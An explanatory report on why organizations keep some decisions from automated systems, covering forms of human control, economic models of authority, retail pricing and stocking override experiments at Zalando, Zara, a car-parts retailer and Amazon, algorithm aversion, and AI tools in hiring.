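# Which decisions organizations keep from automated systems, and why

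## What it means to keep a decision from a machine

Many organizations now let software make decisions that employees used to make. Programs set prices in shops, place orders on stock exchanges, score loan applicants and track targets for armed forces. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, write code and handle office work. The same organizations keep other decisions for people, sometimes at considerable cost. A *retained decision* is one that an organization could hand to an automated system but leaves to a person, wholly or in part. The term excludes decisions that no available system could make, because nobody chose to keep them.

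For *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) interviewed fourteen senior people in stock trading in late 2011. One worked at a firm whose systems were generally fully automated. The firm still employed traders but called them "anti-traders". When the market behaved oddly or a system went down, they wound down the firm's position until someone had worked out what was happening. The firm let software decide each purchase and sale but had people decide whether to carry on trading. It could probably have automated some of that decision too, since another trader in the study described models that sell off their holdings automatically when their forecasts become unreliable.

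### Five ways to keep a decision

The anti-traders had only one kind of control. An organization can keep a decision from a machine in at least five ways, and the differences are clearest when the person responsible is busy, asleep or not paying attention.

| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Makes the choice, with or without the system's advice | There is no decision |
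| Human sign-off | Approves or rejects the action that the system proposes | The action does not happen |
| Override | Replaces the system's decision with a different one | The system's decision stands |
| Limits set in advance | Fixes what the system may do before it runs | The system acts within the old limits |
| Stop authority | Halts a running system | The system keeps running |

Stop authority covers both the right to halt a system and the practical means of doing it, which people often call a kill switch.

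*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a required approval as a gate and a chance to veto as a switch. The two are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. If the person isn't paying attention, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. A third kind of control is a limit set in advance by someone who never sees the individual decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car subject to all three kinds. It asks the driver before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person may have adjusted the braking threshold beforehand.

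Organizations mix the forms in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching them to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and looser supervision elsewhere. It rates individual approval as the strongest and slowest form, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when volumes are high. A firm can make an agent on a long task wait for approval before every action, so the paper goes a little too far in calling this impossible, but the waiting uses up much of the benefit. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from the AI developer Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

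### Formal and real authority

Suppose a purchasing manager must approve every supply contract. Software ranks the bids, and she signs whichever comes first, because checking a ranking properly takes an hour and she has thirty contracts to get through. She formally makes each decision, but the ranking and whoever chose its criteria determine the result.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists two terms for this: *formal authority*, the official right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Their theory concerns a boss and a human subordinate. The boss can always reverse the subordinate's proposal, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. Rubber-stamping is then rational, because she may well pick something worse herself. Overload and urgency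 give the subordinate more real authority, because they leave the boss less time to inform herself.

That argument does not require the subordinate to be human. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI systems that propose a menu of options and frame the trade-offs between them, and concludes that such a system can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. A signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence about who made it. How often managers depart from the system's proposals is better evidence, but it is still ambiguous, because a manager who reads an excellent ranking and always agrees with it leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading it.

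Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement that resembles override and stop authority. In "contingent delegation", the subordinate goes ahead without permission, and the boss may later review the results and halt the activity. Halting an activity already under way is expensive, so she does it only when she discovers a large loss, and lets smaller disagreements pass. The control a person with a stop button really has therefore depends heavily on the cost of intervening.

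### A model of keeping people in charge

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory to show why a firm might not hand a decision over to software, even when the software would decide better. The players in the model are a firm, an employee and an AI.

The firm has several possible projects, and at the start nobody knows which is which. The project that is best for the firm pays the firm B and gives the employee a benefit of βb. The employee's favourite gives the employee b and pays the firm αB. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. Some project is bad enough for both that neither would choose blindly, and doing nothing pays zero. Events then run in this order:

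1. The firm gives the final decision to the employee or to the AI.
2. The employee chooses an amount of effort, e, and at a personal cost g(e) learns what the projects pay with probability e. The AI learns it with probability E, at no extra cost.
3. Whichever of them lacks authority reports what it has learned.
4. The one with authority chooses a project.

If the AI has authority, the firm expects EB + (1 − E)eαB. The AI picks the firm's best project when it can identify that project, and otherwise the firm relies on the employee's findings. If the employee has authority, the firm expects eαB + (1 − e)EB. For any fixed level of effort, the firm expects eE(1 − α)B more when the AI has authority. This advantage comes entirely from cases where both have learned the payoffs and would choose differently.

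But the employee's effort depends on who has authority. When the AI has authority, the employee's research matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the reward for a little more effort is (1 − E)b. When the employee has authority, the reward is (1 − Eβ)b, which is larger whenever interests diverge. An employee working under a capable AI therefore has reason to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and her co-authors put it.

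In an invented example, E is 0.7, α is 0.9, β is 0.2, b is 1, and effort costs e²/2. The employee chooses an effort of 0.86 when in charge and only 0.30 under the AI. The firm gets 0.872B with the employee in charge and 0.781B with the AI in charge. It would have got 0.932B under the AI if the employee had worked equally hard, so putting the employee in charge is better only because it motivates the employee. Once E passes about 0.89, the firm does better with the AI in charge.

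A better AI can leave the firm worse off. Without an AI to fall back on, the employee would investigate everything, and the firm would earn 0.9B with these figures. Athey and colleagues therefore describe firms that deliberately deploy a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, to keep the employee working. Athey told Miller (2020), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that a firm may benefit from leaving people in charge of a decision the AI makes better, because being in charge makes them attentive.

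The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes the firm can motivate people only by giving them authority. A firm that could observe careful research and pay for it would have less need to encourage it by granting authority. The model does show that an AI deciding better doesn't necessarily mean it should decide, though the gap between those two claims narrows as the AI improves.

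### The reasons firms give

Motivation is one of eight common reasons organizations keep a decision from a machine. Two others concern knowledge. People may know things the system doesn't, as when a hiring manager notices something about an applicant that is not in the CV. They may also cope better with rare events, such as a strange road layout around construction work, for which past data offer little guidance.

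A bank's software can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but to act on the estimate, the bank must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief's payment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call working this out "judgment" and assume that only people can do it. They had the prediction software of the 2010s in mind, and the assumption looks much less safe for systems that can reason about a customer's likely reaction.

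Legal duty is another kind of reason. Many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as requiring human involvement in certain decisions, which amounts to a gate. The EU's AI Act requires something closer to a switch. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, or bring the system to a safe halt. The Act also requires a gate for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027.

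Firms also want someone to answer for the outcome, but blame can undermine the control it is supposed to secure. An employee who makes a mistake has an excuse if they followed the system, but not if they overruled it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a worker who doubts an automated maintenance request, and argues that many employees will reject such a request only if the organization protects that choice. The paper presents this as obvious and does not test it, though the incentive makes it plausible.

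Fairness can be a reason to keep a decision with a person or to give it to a machine. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats human oversight as a safeguard against systems that reinforce bias. But the manager may be the one who is biased, and in Athey's hiring example, leaving the manager in charge preserves the preference the firm wanted to remove.

Economists take managers' status seriously as a reason to keep a decision from a machine, though it seldom makes a good official justification. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, authority brings private benefits, such as perks, new skills and a chance to show ability, and people will accept lower pay to have it. A firm that gives software a decision that a manager values may have to compensate that manager or find a new one.

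The remaining reason is the need to stop or reverse errors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents do most of the research work at frontier AI companies, while senior people still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. If those decisions were wrong, the effects would be severe or hard to undo.

### Controllability and two questions

The weight that last reason deserves depends on how well people can control the system. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that allows a person or another outside agent to intervene in an AI system's functioning. It requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

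Both conditions describe the machine, and a machine could meet them while displaying its state faster than anyone can read. A more useful definition of *controllability* is how far people can see in time what a system is doing, judge it, and limit, stop or reverse it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. European rules on the *Resilience of trading systems* oblige firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, but cancelling those orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through.

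Two questions help to separate reasons that concern controllability from reasons that concern something else:

1. Would the reason vanish if the system were more accurate?
2. Would it vanish if the system were easy to watch, stop and reverse?

An energy industry practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted people in the loop at the start, and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. This suggests that a more capable system could eventually take over the decision. A participant in the same study who worked on defence surveillance described a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, whatever the technology can do. Neither a more capable system nor better oversight would remove that reason unless legislators changed the law. When a manager keeps a decision because of private information,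 a more capable system could remove the reason, but a stop button probably wouldn't help much, since it doesn't give the system that information. If a firm worries that mistakes will spread before anyone notices, good monitoring and an easy way to undo them might be enough, even at the same error rate.

The questions also help check whether a firm's stated reason for keeping a decision is its real one. A firm might say it keeps a decision from a machine because of rare events. If it then acquires a system that handles rare events better than its managers do and still keeps the decision, it probably had another reason.

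### When review pays

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a person reviews each one at a cost of $4. The reviewer catches 60% of the system's errors but also wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions, and each wrong change costs $100.

| Per day | 2% wrong, $500 an error | 2% wrong, $5,000 an error | 0.2% wrong, $5,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 20 | 2 |
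| Errors caught | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Losses avoided | $6,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of reviewing | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of spoiling correct decisions | $2,940 | $2,940 | $2,994 |
| Net effect of review | −$940 | +$53,060 | −$994 |

Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors, and greater reversibility reduces the cost of each one. Either can make review cost more than it saves. If 2% of decisions are wrong, review breaks even when an error costs about $578. If 0.2% are wrong, it breaks even at about $5,828. A firm with a 2% error rate and errors that cost $5,000 each would therefore no longer benefit from review if it cut the rate to 0.2% or found a way to undo each error for $500.

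Reviewing every decision is also a crude policy. Suppose that in the 0.2% case the system could flag 100 doubtful decisions a day, and these contained half of its errors. Reviewing only those 100 would gain about $2,300 a day, whereas reviewing all 1,000 loses $994.

The 60% catch rate is the least certain number here, and the model of the drowsy employee suggests that it would fall as errors became rarer. The average cost of an error can also mislead. Suppose that one error in every 10,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost $5,000. The average is then almost $10,000, and reviewing all the decisions of the more accurate system gains about $5,000 a day instead of losing $994. With two errors a day, a $50 million error would occur about once in fourteen years, so the firm could study a decade of its records without finding one and wrongly conclude that the reviewer was a waste of money.

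## Retail prices and stock: when managers may overrule the algorithm

Many large retailers let managers overrule the software, even though most pricing errors cost little. A retailer that marks a dress down too far loses a few euros on each one it sells and can change the price the following week, so paying people to check such decisions seems hard to justify. Some retailers have run experiments to find out whether the managers' changes make money, so the evidence is unusually direct.

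### How Zalando sets a price

Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers in Europe, lets software price the vast majority of its products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe how this works and test what managers add to it. Three of the four worked at Zalando. A product goes on sale at full price, and at some point the company starts to reprice it every week, with a discount of between 0% and 70%:

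1. A forecasting model predicts how many units will sell in each country in the coming week at each of 15 discount levels.
2. An optimizer picks the discount for each product in each country that should earn the most profit, given the available stock and a revenue target.
3. Fixed limits constrain the optimizer. They include a maximum discount and a maximum change from one week to the next, and they prevent drastic moves based on shaky forecasts.
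4. Category managers look at the resulting prices and propose bigger discounts where they think they can do better.
5. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject these proposals.

The category managers can override the software's prices. Each follows one part of the fashion market closely, such as men's outdoor sportswear. The average category contains about 39,000 products, so they pick out the ones where they see room for improvement. They can lower a price but not raise it, and their discount applies in every country, whereas the optimizer chooses a separate one for each.

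Pricing managers approve or reject prices in batches that can contain thousands of products. They consider only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's targets and do not examine individual prices.

Managers at Zalando overrode the algorithm on about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Overridden products therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the others. But managers often step in when a product is selling badly and is overstocked, so the lower profit doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. To judge an override, the company had to find out what the product would have earned without it.

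### What happened when Zalando blocked the overrides

Huelden and colleagues started with a pilot limited to overrides they expected to do badly, because Zalando did not want to risk much money. For each override, they predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, and they ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot used the bottom half, which covered almost 33,000 products in 12 countries. They grouped similar products into clusters to limit the distortion from shoppers switching between them. Then, for 15 days, they blocked the overrides in a random half of the clusters. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

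Without the managers' discounts, prices were about 30% higher and revenue fell by 60%. Profit rose by 237%, but from a small base. With the overrides in place, some groups of these products made money and others lost it, so even a modest gain in euros would be a large percentage.

In the main experiment, Zalando blocked every override on a random share of 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Managers had overridden only about 7% of the product and country combinations, so the effect on the whole range was small. Revenue and profit each fell by an estimated 4%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects on the overridden products were much larger.

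| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: the half with the worst predictions | −60% | +237% |
| Main experiment: all of them | −38% | −13% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Main experiment: the half with the better predictions | −51% | −32% |
| Main experiment: the half with the worse predictions | −21% | +10% (not distinguishable from zero) |

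The pilot and the main experiment measure different things. Suppose that managers make 100 overrides, of which 50 gain €10 each and 50 lose €8 each. Blocking all of them would cost the firm €100, while blocking only the losing ones would save it €400. Someone would conclude that managers should leave prices alone after seeing only the losing overrides, or that overrides hardly matter after seeing only the average. Huelden and colleagues recommend that Zalando use its predictions to allow only the promising overrides.

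If the company's software can predict which overrides will make money, it is not obvious why it didn't set those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the optimizer has to stay within limits that managers can exceed. When the forecast also supports a manager's price, Zalando has two reasons to believe that an unusually large discount is safe. If they are right, managers add value partly because they are allowed to make big changes, and the company could get some of that benefit by loosening the optimizer's limits. The experiments can't separate this effect from that of the managers' knowledge of fashion.

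There are other reasons for caution about the screening policy. Blocking the worse half raised profit far less clearly in the main experiment than in the pilot, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Both experiments were also short, and higher prices left more clothes unsold, which Zalando would have had to clear later, probably at a discount. The managers didn't know that anyone was blocking their decisions. If they knew software would screen each one, they might put less work into them, as the employee does in Athey and her co-authors' model when the AI has the final say.

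### What buyers know about new products

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied overrides of an algorithm's stocking suggestions at an American car parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store. The tool flagged parts that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions and kept the parts.

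The retailer wanted to know whether buyers overrode the tool out of pride or because they knew something it did not take into account. For 12 months, it followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market. Most car parts are in the mature or declining stage, so the losses outweighed the gains.

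The explanation is probably specific to the trade. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the original manufacturer. The retailer therefore has hardly any sales data for a new part, but the manufacturer's staff already know how often it fails and who is buying it. In interviews, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that buyers and suppliers constantly exchange this kind of news. It is soft information, shared in conversation and not entered into forecasting systems. For a brake pad that has been on the market for ten years, the sales record probably contains most of what a buyer could learn from suppliers.

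If this is right, the buyers have something useful to contribute but contribute it at the wrong point. A later experiment by Kesavan and others, also at an American car-parts chain, let people adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science*, these adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average. They helped most for parts with high margins, a short sales history or a large supplier. The two experiments involved different decisions, so the difference between −5.77% and +4.92% doesn't measure the value of having people adjust inputs instead of outputs. Still, a buyer who corrects a forecast leaves the rest of the calculation to the software instead of replacing all of it with a veto.

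The same introduction describes experiments by Balakrishnan and others that suggest why people use private information badly. Participants predicting demand tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. A buyer who always moves the algorithm's forecast 30% of the way towards her own will adjust too little when a supplier has just told her about a surge in orders, and too much when she only has a hunch. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then tell when they had extra information.

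Overrides also affect what the software learns. A pricing system that never tries a 50% discount has no direct evidence of how many people would buy at that price unless a manager insists on it. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary of work by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, concludes that early overrides are valuable for this reason, whereas later ones are most valuable when they correct errors. The benefit depends on managers whose judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to be informative but isn't so biased that it spoils the result. A firm therefore has a reason to tolerate some unprofitable overrides on new products, though that reason weakens as data accumulate.

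### Habit at Zara

None of this explains why people override a system on products they have no special knowledge of. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, looked for the causes at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country decides how far to cut prices, with support from a small committee. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended these cuts raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced the software widely in 2010, it deliberately left managers free to ignore the recommendations, and they often did so.

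Before the software arrived, managers used a rule of thumb based on how long the remaining stock would take to sell, and they merged price categories so that they had fewer prices to set. Data from seven sales campaigns showed that they still used this rule. In countries where Zara owned its shops, each additional week that a product's stock would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that the manager would depart from the recommendation, and each additional price to set with a 6.8% higher probability. Slow-selling stock made managers anxious to cut prices even though their task was to maximize revenue, and a heavy workload pushed them back towards what they were used to. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when their workload was heavier.

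Zara then changed the managers' screen. It first added the revenue figure that the software was trying to maximize, which made no significant difference. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from a baseline of 46.4%. Zara hadn't changed how the software calculated its recommendations, so a fix to the calculation can't explain the increase. Franchise managers still departed from the recommendations over 40% of the time, and the study doesn't establish that all of those departures were mistakes.

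### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have another explanation, which does not depend on old habits. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five studies with 2,367 participants in total.

In one of the studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how well real former applicants had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants were first randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's results, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus paid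 $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the applicant's actual result.

The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so it did not depend on pride in their own forecasts.

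A category manager is in much the same position as the laboratory participants who watched the model. Demand forecasts are nearly always wrong by some amount, and she sees the results every week. Some category managers at Zalando said in interviews that they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked. But the laboratory participants had no information that the model lacked, so choosing themselves over the model was a bad bet. A manager may have such information, so it would be wrong to treat every override as aversion.

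Later work makes the tendency look less general and easier to change. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments if people start out fairly trusting and lose that trust when they see errors, as those experiments roughly suggest. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 on a standardized scale, but changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had an effect of 0.55. Zara's reference point is a change of this kind.

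*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. In a pricing experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants handed decisions to an algorithm between 45% and 86% of the time, and significantly more often when they could override it. A retailer might therefore keep an override even if each use loses a little money, because managers would otherwise resist the software altogether. This argument applies mainly to firms that need their managers' consent, and it is weaker once the software sets prices by default, as Zalando's does.

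### When the best plan crosses job boundaries

Managers' jobs can interfere with an algorithm even when the managers are willing to use it. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* reports a ten-month ethnographic study of a large online clothing retailer, which it calls AlgoCo. The company employed more than 100 data scientists and used algorithms in many departments.

AlgoCo divided its buying by product. One buyer planned denim for the plus-size women's range, another planned men's denim, and each had separate performance targets. Data scientists built an algorithm to recommend which styles each buyer should stock. They and the buyers then noticed that its recommendations changed when it planned for a whole team at once, and that the combined plans were better by the company's measures. A combined plan could include masculine styles for women, which tended to fall between two buyers' areas, or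 clothes that sold well together but were planned by different buyers.

AlgoCo had divided the work because one person can't plan an entire clothing range. Software doesn't need such small portions, so the job boundaries only ruled out good plans. People kept the choice between masculine and feminine styles for women because of how the company had arranged their jobs, not because anyone had decided that a human should make it. To hand that choice to software, AlgoCo had to change who was responsible for what, and by the end of the study it had begun to reconsider its structure. The gains were estimates based on past sales, though, and would leave out the value of clear responsibility for a product range.

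### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

Amazon went much further in changing its managers' jobs. Its vendor managers used to negotiate with brands and decide how much of a product to buy, where to store it and what to pay, and the job was prestigious. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, TheWrap's extract from the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*.

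The transfer took years. Standard forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 popular products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. The machine-learning team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what employees had ordered. Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' software as advice. In 2015 Amazon renamed the project from Project Yoda to "Hands off the Wheel". Vendor managers were now supposed to let the system act, and senior executives set high targets for the share of actions it should complete without human involvement.

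Amazon gradually made it harder for managers to override its automated ordering. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based partly on unnamed employees, managers could at first change an order easily, for example by ordering more when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign. As the forecasts improved, Amazon discouraged such changes and required people to justify them, and the pressure to automate made people reluctant to try. Some changes, Kantrowitz reports, needed approval from a more senior manager. This in effect reversed human sign-off, since people now needed permission to depart from the machine's decision. Vendor managers' formal authority to change orders was much less useful once they had to justify each change.

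Amazon also automated part of its negotiation with brands. From about 2016, a brand that wanted to take part in a short promotion called a lightning deal entered its offer in an online portal, and software determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would buy.

Vendor managers kept the work of finding out why the system had gone wrong. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second extract from the book, describes a case in which forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks, were missing. Ralf Herbrich, who ran machine learning at Amazon, ordered a review of the data and found 58,000 different colour categories, many of them misspellings. Standardizing the colours solved the problem. Overriding the sock order would have fixed one week's stock but left the error in place. Herbrich said the job had changed from producing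 outputs, such as how many units to buy, to correcting inputs.

Many vendor managers became product or programme managers, who develop new services. One former employee knew of product categories that had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Amazon (2020) said the purpose was to reassign people to new work, not to eliminate jobs. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has since told employees that the company will need fewer people in some current jobs (Fortune, 2025). Amazon has cut 30,000 corporate roles, nearly 10% of the total, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift*. These cuts span the whole company, so they are weak evidence about Hands off the Wheel in particular.

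The evidence that Amazon's software makes better decisions than its vendor managers did comes mainly from people who worked there. Amazon has not published an experiment like Zalando's. Knowing about the advertising campaign is the kind of information that made overrides valuable at the car-parts retailer. But Amazon could collect that information from brands as data, and then it would not need a manager to pass it on.

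Amazon offers similar automation to the independent sellers on its site. In *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, Amazon vice president Westmoreland (2026) announced that an AI agent can monitor conditions and adjust prices or restock around the clock, even when the seller isn't logged in. Earlier versions acted on request and with the seller's permission, whereas the seller now sets limits in advance. Westmoreland reports that sellers accept the assistant's recommendations more than 90% of the time, which could mean that the advice is good or that few sellers check it.

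### Information, habit, status and danger

Private information justifies some of these overrides, but probably a minority. At the car-parts retailer, it seems to have helped only with new products, yet buyers vetoed more than half of all the suggestions. At Zalando, the half of the overrides with better predictions made money as a group, although some of that gain may have come from the limits on the optimizer. Private information supports giving managers a say over new products or over the forecast and leaving the rest to software, which is less authority than most managers have.

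Habit is also a well-supported explanation. Zara's managers kept following a rule that the software was supposed to replace, especially where the rule made their work easier. Zalando's managers still choose one discount for all countries, mainly because nobody could set thousands of prices separately for each country. Status is harder to assess because none of these studies measured how much managers valued being in charge. The car-parts retailer suspected its buyers of pride. Amazon's vendor managers lost a job that people had admired, but many seem to have accepted the change calmly, perhaps because they owned Amazon shares and had other good jobs to go to.

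The danger of a wrong price explains very little about why retailers let managers overrule pricing software. Zalando lets pricing managers approve thousands of prices at a time and lets category managers exceed the limits it sets for its software. It would be unlikely to do either if it were worried about the harm a single wrong price could do. Serious pricing failures do happen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that algorithms priced at $23 million, and a fault that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. But a minimum and a maximum price would prevent both kinds of error more reliably than a manager who looks at a few prices a week. The case for human review is stronger when a price commits the firm to something it can't easily undo, as when Zillow bought houses at prices based on its software's estimates.

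Retailers would have a much stronger reason to withdraw managers' overrides if the systems had better data on new products. Making the systems easier to control would give them little reason to do so, because they can already see and change their prices and switch the software off.

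## Hiring and dismissal: why a person makes the final choice

Employers have automated much of the work that leads up to hiring and dismissal, but they usually leave the final decision to a person. Mistakes in these decisions are harder to correct than a bad price, which a shop can change the following week. A wrongly dismissed worker loses an income and may take the employer to court, and a wrongly rejected applicant will probably never find out about the mistake.

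### From the job advert to the dismissal

The table shows a common division of the work in 2025 and 2026. The biggest difference is between ordinary employers and platforms, companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that give people work through an app.

| Step | What software commonly does | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Searches for candidates and ranks them | Setting the requirements, deciding whom to approach |
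| Screening | Scores CVs and tests | Setting the pass mark, reading the borderline cases |
| Interviewing | Asks standard questions and reports on the answers | Later interviews, especially for senior jobs |
| Choosing | Recommends candidates | The job offer |
| Rating | On platforms, turns customer reviews into scores | In ordinary firms, the appraisal |
| Dismissing | On platforms, flags suspected fraud and suspends accounts | Permanent dismissal, at least officially |

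Employers rely on software most at the start of hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a talent search system whose new ranking method raised its click-through conversion rate by about 17% in a nine-day online test. That suggests users liked the results, but it doesn't show that the candidates could do the job. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded interviews with no interviewer present are replacing face-to-face ones, and that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers.

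A person who approves job offers reviews only the applicants who reach that stage. In an experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, which produced a report for recruiters. Only 1,108 completed it. Recruiters still made the selections, but about three quarters of the applicants had already dropped out without anyone deciding to reject them.

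### Hiring against the test

If managers know things about applicants that a test misses, the people they hire despite lower ratings should do well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined this at 15 firms employing low-skill service workers. The firms introduced a job test at 131 locations, at different times. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After testing began, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer.

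The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. They divided this count by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants. Suppose three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager hired the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. Without this adjustment, a manager with only green applicants would seem to follow the ratings more closely than one who had a real choice.

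Managers who made exceptions more often hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. This should not have happened if managers had made exceptions only when they knew better. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether managers were giving up some length of service to get workers who were better in other ways, and found this unlikely. In an early version of their paper, they blamed the exceptions on bias. In the 2017 revision, they allowed that managers sometimes know better but are also sometimes biased or mistaken.

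The comparison has a weakness, because managers were not randomly assigned their exception rates. A green applicant who turns down an offer can look like one the manager passed over, and an unpleasant workplace probably has both more refused offers and more resignations. That could explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because the result held up across different ways of measuring exceptions.

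These jobs also make a favourable test case because employers fill them in large numbers and length of service is easy to record. This provides plenty of data, as there was for the car-parts retailer's older products. The result is weaker evidence about choosing a head of research, since a firm might make only one such hire in five years and still disagree five years later about whether it was a good one.

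### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

A manager who uses a job test can still meet the applicant. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied hiring in which an AI voice agent conducted some of the interviews instead. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, on 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, as ERE reported in *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 53,660 of these to either the AI or a human interviewer, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. In every case, a human recruiter then assessed the interview alongside a standardized test and decided whether to make an offer.

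| Outcome among all applicants | AI interview compared with human interview |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | +12% |
| Started the job | +18% |
| Still employed after 30 days | +17% |

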